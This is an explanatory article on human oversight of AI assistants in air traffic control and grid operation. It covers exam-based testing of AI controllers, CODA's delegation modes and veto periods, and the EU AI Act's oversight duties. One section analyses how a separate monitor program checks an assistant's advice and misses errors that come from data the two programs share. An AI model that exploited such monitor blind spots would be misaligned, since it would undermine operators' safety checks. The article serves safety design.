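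Requiring a minimum number of hours does little to protect controllers' skills if the assistant does most of the planning during those hours. A controller could spend all 14 hours accepting recommended turns without planning any. Limiting the software to recommendations, rather than giving it direct control, may not solve this, since Manzey and colleagues describe mixed findings on whether less automation preserves operators' skills.

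A better rule might also require controllers to solve a minimum number of conflicts unaided. The assistant could hide its recommendation for five routine conflicts an hour and show it only if the controller asked or time was running short. If making a plan takes a minute and carefully checking a recommendation takes 30 seconds, this would add two and a half minutes of work an hour. Reviewers could later compare the controller's plans with the hidden recommendations to see which kinds of conflict each handles better.

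## Testing assistants beforehand and limiting what they decide

When controllers have too little time to check advice, somebody has to test the assistant before it enters service, limit what it may decide, or have other software check it. These measures spare the controller much of the checking, but they don't catch every error.

### An exam for trainee controllers

Project Bluebird has tested AI agents on part of the exam that British trainee controllers take. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*. New trainees at NATS, the British air traffic control company, take a five-month basic course that follows the national regulator's requirements. It includes about 30 practice exercises in a simulator, all set in a fictional airspace called Medway. The researchers rebuilt the exercises in their own simulator.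 Developers could run their agents on the practice exercises as often as they liked, but could not see the exam exercises.

In the exam, each agent controlled all the traffic in three half-hour simulations while an instructor watched. The instructor graded four areas of competence on a four-level scale and wrote a report with the evidence for each grade. A separate assessor then read the three reports together and judged each area satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The exam has no fixed pass mark. A candidate may fail for a repeated flaw but rarely for an isolated slip.

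Hawk follows rules that its developers based on interviews with experts, and Falcon uses an optimisation program to search for safe and efficient routes, so neither agent is a language model.

| | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
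| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination with other sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

Both agents failed on safety, although the assessors' comments mention no loss of separation by either. Instructors expect a controller to *ensure* separation, so that aircraft will stay apart even if the controller gives no further instructions, the wind changes or a pilot is slow to turn. One assessment of Hawk lists an unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation.

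This strict standard makes a short exam much more informative. By the rule of three, 90 minutes without a loss of separation rules out only rates above two an hour, and a rate of two an hour would be catastrophic. Seven errors of technique in 90 minutes, however, are enough to show that something is wrong. Similarly, a driving examiner fails a learner who never looks in the mirror, even if the learner doesn't crash.

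The grades depend on judgement, so the researchers asked at least seven instructors to grade each of 19 half-hour runs, some performed by trainees and some by agents. The average correlation between instructors' rankings was 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. This shows clear agreement, but a borderline grade could still depend on which instructor gives it. The instructors were as consistent in grading the agents as in grading the trainees.

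Hawk may have improved partly because the exam was familiar. Its developers used the assessors' detailed comments on its first attempt to make it detect conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance. Carvell and colleagues describe only one set of three exam exercises, so Hawk apparently took the same exam again. New exercises would measure its improvement more fairly.

### What the exam leaves out

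The researchers left out communication and human factors, two of the six areas NATS grades trainees on. The agents sent instructions through software instead of by radio, and the agreements with neighbouring sectors were fixed in advance. The course is only the first stage of training, so a human who passed it would still be far from qualified to control live traffic.

The biggest gap in these tests is that they didn't examine trust, since the humans involved were examiners and nobody received any advice. An agent that controls traffic well by itself could still be a poor assistant if its advice arrived late or controllers couldn't follow its plans. Falcon's solutions might be hard to follow because they looked less like the techniques that controllers learn. The results also don't show how many of Hawk's errors a controller would have caught. The researchers could test this by having controllers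 do the same exercises with the agents' recommendations and normal deadlines, then comparing the results with those of the controllers alone and the agents alone.

Three exercises are also a small sample for software. Instructors have watched a trainee for months before the exam, and they can reasonably assume that a person who handles one crossing conflict will handle a similar one. An agent may fail on a case that looks easy to people. But it can take thousands of exams. An agent would need 3,000 simulated hours without a loss of separation to show with 95% confidence that it loses separation less than once in 1,000 hours. Computers could run these hours quickly, though instructors couldn't watch them all.

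Simulated hours also count only for situations that the simulator reproduces. Carvell and colleagues compared their simulator with recorded trainee sessions and found average horizontal errors of less than 0.3 nautical miles. In the least accurate exercise, 8% of aircraft fell outside their limits of 2.5 miles horizontally and 500 feet vertically, so the researchers checked those aircraft by hand. This accuracy seems good enough for an exam with carefully built conflicts, but it would be less reassuring for an assistant that routinely left only half a mile of margin.

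### Which decisions to delegate

An organisation can limit the authority it gives even a well-tested assistant. The European project CODA has worked out detailed rules for dividing tasks between a controller and an assistant. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes these rules, which come mainly from the French civil aviation school ENAC, with a contribution from the Dutch aerospace centre NLR.

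CODA handles routine work, such as transponder code changes, standard arrival routes and preparations for handing an aircraft to the next sector. Keeping aircraft apart is always the controller's job. CODA may not take over conflict detection or any task for a flight in a suspected conflict. It may take on other tasks only if their consequences are limited and the controller can see, interrupt and reverse what it does.

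Whether an assistant should handle a task depends on the purpose and circumstances as well as the type of task. A speed change that smooths the flow of traffic may be suitable for an assistant, but the same change isn't if its purpose is to keep two aircraft apart. A controller might also be deliberately delaying a routine instruction to keep options open for a plan that the software has no information about.

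CODA has three modes, which differ most in what happens when the controller is too busy to respond.

| Mode | What CODA does | If the controller does not respond |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Monitors and informs | The controller keeps the task |
| Proactive-Light | Offers to take over a task | The controller keeps the task |
| Proactive-Strong | Announces that it is taking over a task | CODA goes ahead |

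The software chooses the mode from the traffic, the number of routine tasks and, where sensors are available, an estimate of the controller's mental state. It rates each from 1 (low) to 3 (high), both now and for the near future, and calculates

score = *w* × current rating + (1 − *w*) × predicted rating

where *w* is the weight given to the present. With *w* at 0.5, traffic that is medium now and high soon scores 2.5. The highest of the three scores counts, and it must stay above a threshold for some time before the mode changes, which prevents rapid switching. CODA can't enter its strongest mode without a reliable estimate of the controller's mental state.

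The written description of these rules limits the strongest mode to heavy traffic combined with many tasks, but under the formula either could be enough on its own. The designers should resolve this mismatch before anyone uses CODA, because controllers need to predict what it will do.

Delegation could also give controllers more time to check advice on conflicts. In the earlier example, the controller had time to check 60 of the 90 advisories that arrived in an hour. If CODA saved 15 minutes of routine work, the controller could check all 90. But if CODA took over 60 tasks and the controller spent five seconds looking at each, this supervision would take five of the 15 minutes, and the controller could check only 80 advisories.

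These savings are hypothetical. Veyrié and colleagues developed the rules in workshops with eight experienced controllers and some students, and did not measure performance. Causse, Imbert and colleagues (2025) write in *Digital Assistant in Aviation* that CODA balanced workload and preserved controllers' awareness of the traffic in simulations, but they give no figures. They also describe the strongest mode as "full task delegation", which sounds much broader than the restricted list of routine tasks.

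American officials have similarly limited their AI project. A participant told Ogozalek and Pawlyk (*How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence*, 2026) that the project was not focused on "safety critical functions". The flight-path changes AVweb described would arrive up to two hours before a conflict, leaving plenty of time for a person to check them.

### When a veto is real

In CODA's strongest mode, the controller originally had five seconds to veto a takeover. Controllers in the last workshop called this "much too short" and said ten seconds would be better and fifteen better still. They also wanted to be able to take a task back until CODA started carrying it out, a moment the designers call the commit point. Only two controllers took part in that workshop, but a simple calculation supports them.

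To use a veto, the controller has to notice the announcement, find a reason to object and press a button. Suppose pressing the button takes one second and checking follows Lijo's curve, on which 30 seconds of checking catches 80% of errors. The table shows the share of wrong actions a controller would stop.

| Time allowed for a veto | Controller notices after 2 seconds | Controller notices after 8 seconds, when a radio call ends |
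|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 10% | 0% |
| 10 seconds | 31% | 5% |
| 15 seconds | 47% | 28% |
| 30 seconds | 77% | 68% |

With five seconds, the controller can object but will hardly ever have time to find a reason to. The longer periods are much better. The delay does almost no harm when the decision is about a transponder code, but waiting that long may be impossible for an urgent turn.

If the controller can't respond in time, the choice between approval and veto determines what happens. Doing nothing can be the more harmful default. With 2% of actions wrong and the penalties used earlier (1000 for a wrong action, 40 for failing to take a right one), going ahead has an expected loss of 20 and doing nothing a loss of about 39. If a wrong action did ten times as much harm, going ahead would lose 200, and the assistant should wait for approval. In general, with *L* for the harm from a wrong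 action and *M* for the harm from missing a right one, going ahead is better when the share of wrong actions is below

*M* / (*L* + *M*)

which is about 3.8% with the original penalties.

The action's reversibility matters because it affects *L*. A wrong transponder code is a nuisance until somebody corrects it. Patriot's automatic mode also gave its crews a veto, but if a crew didn't use it in time, the system could destroy a friendly aircraft. A turn gradually becomes less reversible. The controller can tell the pilot to turn back, but the aircraft will have used up some of the time and space needed for another solution. The commit point comes when a correction can no longer restore a safe margin, which may be well after the controller gives the instruction.

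A rough division of authority follows from this.

| | Controller has time to check | Controller has no time to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to undo** | The assistant recommends, or acts after a usable veto period | The assistant acts and reports what it did |
| **Hard to undo** | The controller must approve | The assistant acts only if earlier tests justify it |

Collision avoidance belongs in the bottom-right cell, which is the hard case. If the tests don't justify giving the assistant authority, the organisation should leave the decision to people and accept that they will sometimes be too slow. Either way, it has to decide beforehand which instruction takes priority when two conflict, as the collision over Überlingen showed.

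### A second program that checks the first

Software can check an advisory in far less time than a person. A separate program, or monitor, could project the recommended turn, compare it with all nearby tracks and block it if two aircraft would come too close. If 2% of advisories are wrong and the monitor catches 95% of these, only 0.1% of all advisories are wrong and still reach the controller. That is well below the 0.87% error rate at which a careful check by the controller becomes worthwhile.

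But this calculation assumes that the monitor is equally likely to catch every error. Suppose that a fifth of the errors come from faulty data that both programs use, such as a frozen radar feed or a missing clearance, and that the monitor catches none of them. The share of advisories that are wrong and get through is then

2% × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.48%

which is nearly five times as high. Improving the monitor so that it catches 99% of the other errors would lower this only to about 0.42%. Halving the share of errors that come from common data would lower it to 0.29%. A buyer should therefore ask where the monitor gets its data before asking how clever it is.

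The controller's job also changes, because more than 80% of the remaining errors in this example come from data the two programs share. The controller therefore gains little by repeating the monitor's geometry. A quick check for information that neither program has, such as a storm a pilot has just reported, would be far more useful.

The monitor will also block some good advice. If it blocks 1% of correct advisories, then out of 1,000 advisories it will block about ten correct ones along with 19 incorrect ones. This does less harm than needless rejections by a controller, because the assistant can often produce another plan within a second. If it can't, it should still report the conflict.

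A monitor is also easier to test than an assistant. If testers plant 60 varied errors in a simulator and the monitor catches them all, they can be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of errors of those kinds. Showing directly that an assistant's error rate is below 0.1% takes far more work, because it requires about 3,000 verified successes. However, the monitor test covers only the kinds of error that testers have thought of.

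### GridMind and its power-system tools

A related approach is to prevent a language model from producing figures itself. *GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) describes a prototype from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States that lets grid operators ask questions in ordinary language. Language models interpret the request, choose the calculations and explain the results, but established power-system software does the calculations. Automatic checks then test, for example, whether the software found a solution and whether power supply and demand balance. Kibaek Kim says in Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* that all the results come from "trusted, tested tools" and are verified before the user sees them.

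This should prevent most invented figures. The researchers tried six language models on a standard test grid with 118 connection points, and all six always found the cheapest workable way to run it.

Results varied more on a task that required more judgement. The researchers asked six models for the five power lines whose loss would be most serious. Five models chose the same lines and reported a maximum overload of 137%. The sixth, GPT-5 Mini, chose one different line and reported 165%. Jin and colleagues suggest that it may have found a problem that the others missed, but they had no reference answer to compare it with. Even if the software calculated every figure correctly, the language models still decided which results mattered.

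In one sample run, the grid needed 4,242 megawatts, but the reported generation was only 3,868, a gap of nearly 9%. The power-system software still reported that it had found a solution, and an automatic quality check gave the result 7.2 out of 10. The language model pointed out the gap and suggested possible causes, including a mismatch in how the software reported the totals. This was useful, but the automatic checks should have stopped the result. An operator planning for the next day could investigate the gap, but one dealing with an overloaded line would have to decide right away whether to trust the rest of the answer.

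GridMind's tools can't correct faulty data either. If the grid model shows an open switch as closed, they will calculate precise figures for the wrong grid layout. An independent monitor would need another source of data, such as direct measurements of the current in nearby lines.

Analyzing possible line failures took 25 to 93 seconds, depending on the model. That could fit within the 15 minutes an operator may have to relieve an overloaded line, but it would take up much of the time available to resolve an aircraft conflict.

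Other systems have similar problems. *Grid-Mind* (2026) describes an unrelated agent that assesses new connections to a grid. It has fixed safety rules and three layers of protection against invented figures, yet it passed only 49 of 56 test cases in its latest run. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) reviews AI agents in power systems and three other fields. It finds that developers in all four made limited use of formal verification and of monitoring during operation.

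### What the rules require

In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its AI guidance, which is meant for developers and is not a law. According to Veyrié and colleagues, it covers systems that work with people under human oversight, including assistants that recommend actions and more advanced ones that reallocate tasks during operation. Under the guidance, developers should document which tasks belong to the human and which to the AI, and give users explanations they can understand in time.

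The EU's AI Act is binding, and its Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The article also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it.

These duties do not apply yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026, partly because official standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules for a listed set of high-risk uses will apply from December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028. When members voted for the changes in June, the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) stated that the law's main provisions would remain.

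The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in electricity supply and systems that set priorities for emergency dispatch, so the 2027 date matters most to grid operators and dispatchers. Aviation has its own safety law, and the Act mostly affects it by requiring EU officials to take the Act's requirements into account when they write aviation rules. Purely military systems are exempt, so the Act doesn't cover those used by battle managers, who may have the least time to check advice.

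Companies that follow the official standards can presume they comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. By October 2026, however, the standards bodies had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. No official standard yet specifies how much time or information an overseer needs.

*Human Factors Guidance for the Integration of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Smith, Roth and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Federal Aviation Administration, gives design guidance for tools that raise alerts, diagnose faults or recommend plans in air traffic control, traffic flow management and maintenance. It is intended for the specialists, engineers and managers who develop and buy these tools. They are the right audience because they can still change a tool that gives controllers too little time, but the guidance doesn't legally require them to.

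### Asking people to oversee what they can't check

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act makes excessive demands on high-risk systems and that the 2026 changes only postponed the problem. Her complaint is about regulation in general, but a more specific objection from the control room is that the law requires people to do something they have no time to do.

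A controller with 15 seconds to check a suggested turn may be unable to test it properly, even with a thorough understanding of automation bias. Tatasciore and Loft found that reminders to check carefully may not help either. Formal oversight could then mainly serve to assign blame. The employer names the controller as the overseer, the log records that the controller pressed "accept", and after an accident the controller appears to have failed in a duty that nobody could have carried out. Controllers have reason to worry about this, and their international federation, IFATCA, took up liability in *ATCO skills with the use of Artificial Intelligence and legal liability* (2025).

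Defenders of the law can reply that Article 14 mainly binds the companies that make the system, which must build something people can oversee, with measures that suit its risks, autonomy and setting. If an assistant sends more advisories than a controller can check, the fault lies in the design or in how the employer uses it. Oversight can also take forms other than approving every action, such as restricting the assistant to certain tasks, switching it off in a storm and reviewing a sample of its advice after the shift.

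This reply is mostly right, but it is weaker when people have only seconds to respond. The article requires effective oversight while the system is in use, so testing beforehand would not be enough by itself. Yet nobody can meaningfully review a collision-avoidance order in five seconds. For such systems, regulators would do better to accept strong evidence from earlier tests, together with a person who can switch the system off, than to insist on a veto that nobody has time to use.

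For slower decisions, regulators could require organisations to measure how many planted errors their controllers catch in a simulator with realistic traffic and deadlines. If controllers catch only two out of 20, the organisation can't credibly claim that its controllers oversee the advice. It would have to send them fewer advisories, or accept that the assistant is in effect making the decisions and test it to the standard for a system that does so.
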